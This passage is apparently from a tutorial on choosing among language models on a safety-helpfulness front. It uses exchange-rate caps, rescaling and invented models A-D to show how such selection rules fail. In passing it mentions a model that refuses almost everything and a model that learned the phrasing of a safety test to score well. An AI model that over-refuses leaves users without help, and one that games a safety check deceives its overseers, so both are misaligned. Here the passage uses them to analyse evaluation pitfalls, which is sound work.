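Both caps and knees depend on how developers scale the objectives, which is why the translation model that wrote English had an exchange rate of only 0.29. Rescaling each objective by its best and worst values removes the effect of units but makes the scale depend on the extreme solutions. The table shows the worst exchange rate for each of the invented models before and after rescaling.

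| Model | Original scores | Rescaled | Rescaled after removing D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 15.6 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| D | 5.6 | 8.8 | – |

After rescaling, a cap of 10 no longer removes C. If the developer drops D from the comparison, the safety scores run only from 0.90 to 1.00, so small differences in safety count for much more. A cap of 5 then removes A, the best all-round model, and keeps the model that refuses almost everything. Fixing the scale before looking at the candidates is safer. For example, the scale could run from the lowest score a user would accept to the highest that seems achievable.

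A single cap also treats all objectives alike. In the two-action maths example, a cap of 1 would keep the guess (rate 0.9) and remove the worked solution (rate 1.1). Developers can set a different cap for each direction, but they then have to decide how much brevity to give up for each unit of correctness gained, much as they would when choosing weights.

A strict cap can favour extreme solutions. Among the solutions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), the worst trade-off rate is 1 for each extreme and about 1.2 for the balanced solution, so a cap of 1.1 removes only the balanced one.

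A cap on the exchange rate between two objectives does not limit the total loss in either one. Suppose each 0.01 gain in safety lowers helpfulness by 0.05, all the way from a model with safety 0.80 and helpfulness 1.00 to one with safety 1.00 and helpfulness 0. The exchange rate is 5 everywhere on this front, so every model passes a cap of 10, including the last one, which is useless. A minimum helpfulness score would exclude that model. Lexicographic priority and gating also protect an objective without using exchange rates, if the developer knows which objective comes first.

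Some users, such as a developer who must prevent answers on a few very dangerous topics, want an extreme solution, and a cap of 10 would remove the model they need. As with ε-dominance, this mistake is easier to correct after the search, on a finished list of solutions, than during it.

Finally, a cap cannot correct a faulty proxy. The sixth model from the first section, which had learned the phrasing of the safety test, shares the front only with D. Choosing D over that model would lose 0.60 of safety to gain 0.02 of helpfulness, a rate of 30. A cap of 10 would therefore remove D and leave only the model that had learned the test's phrasing.
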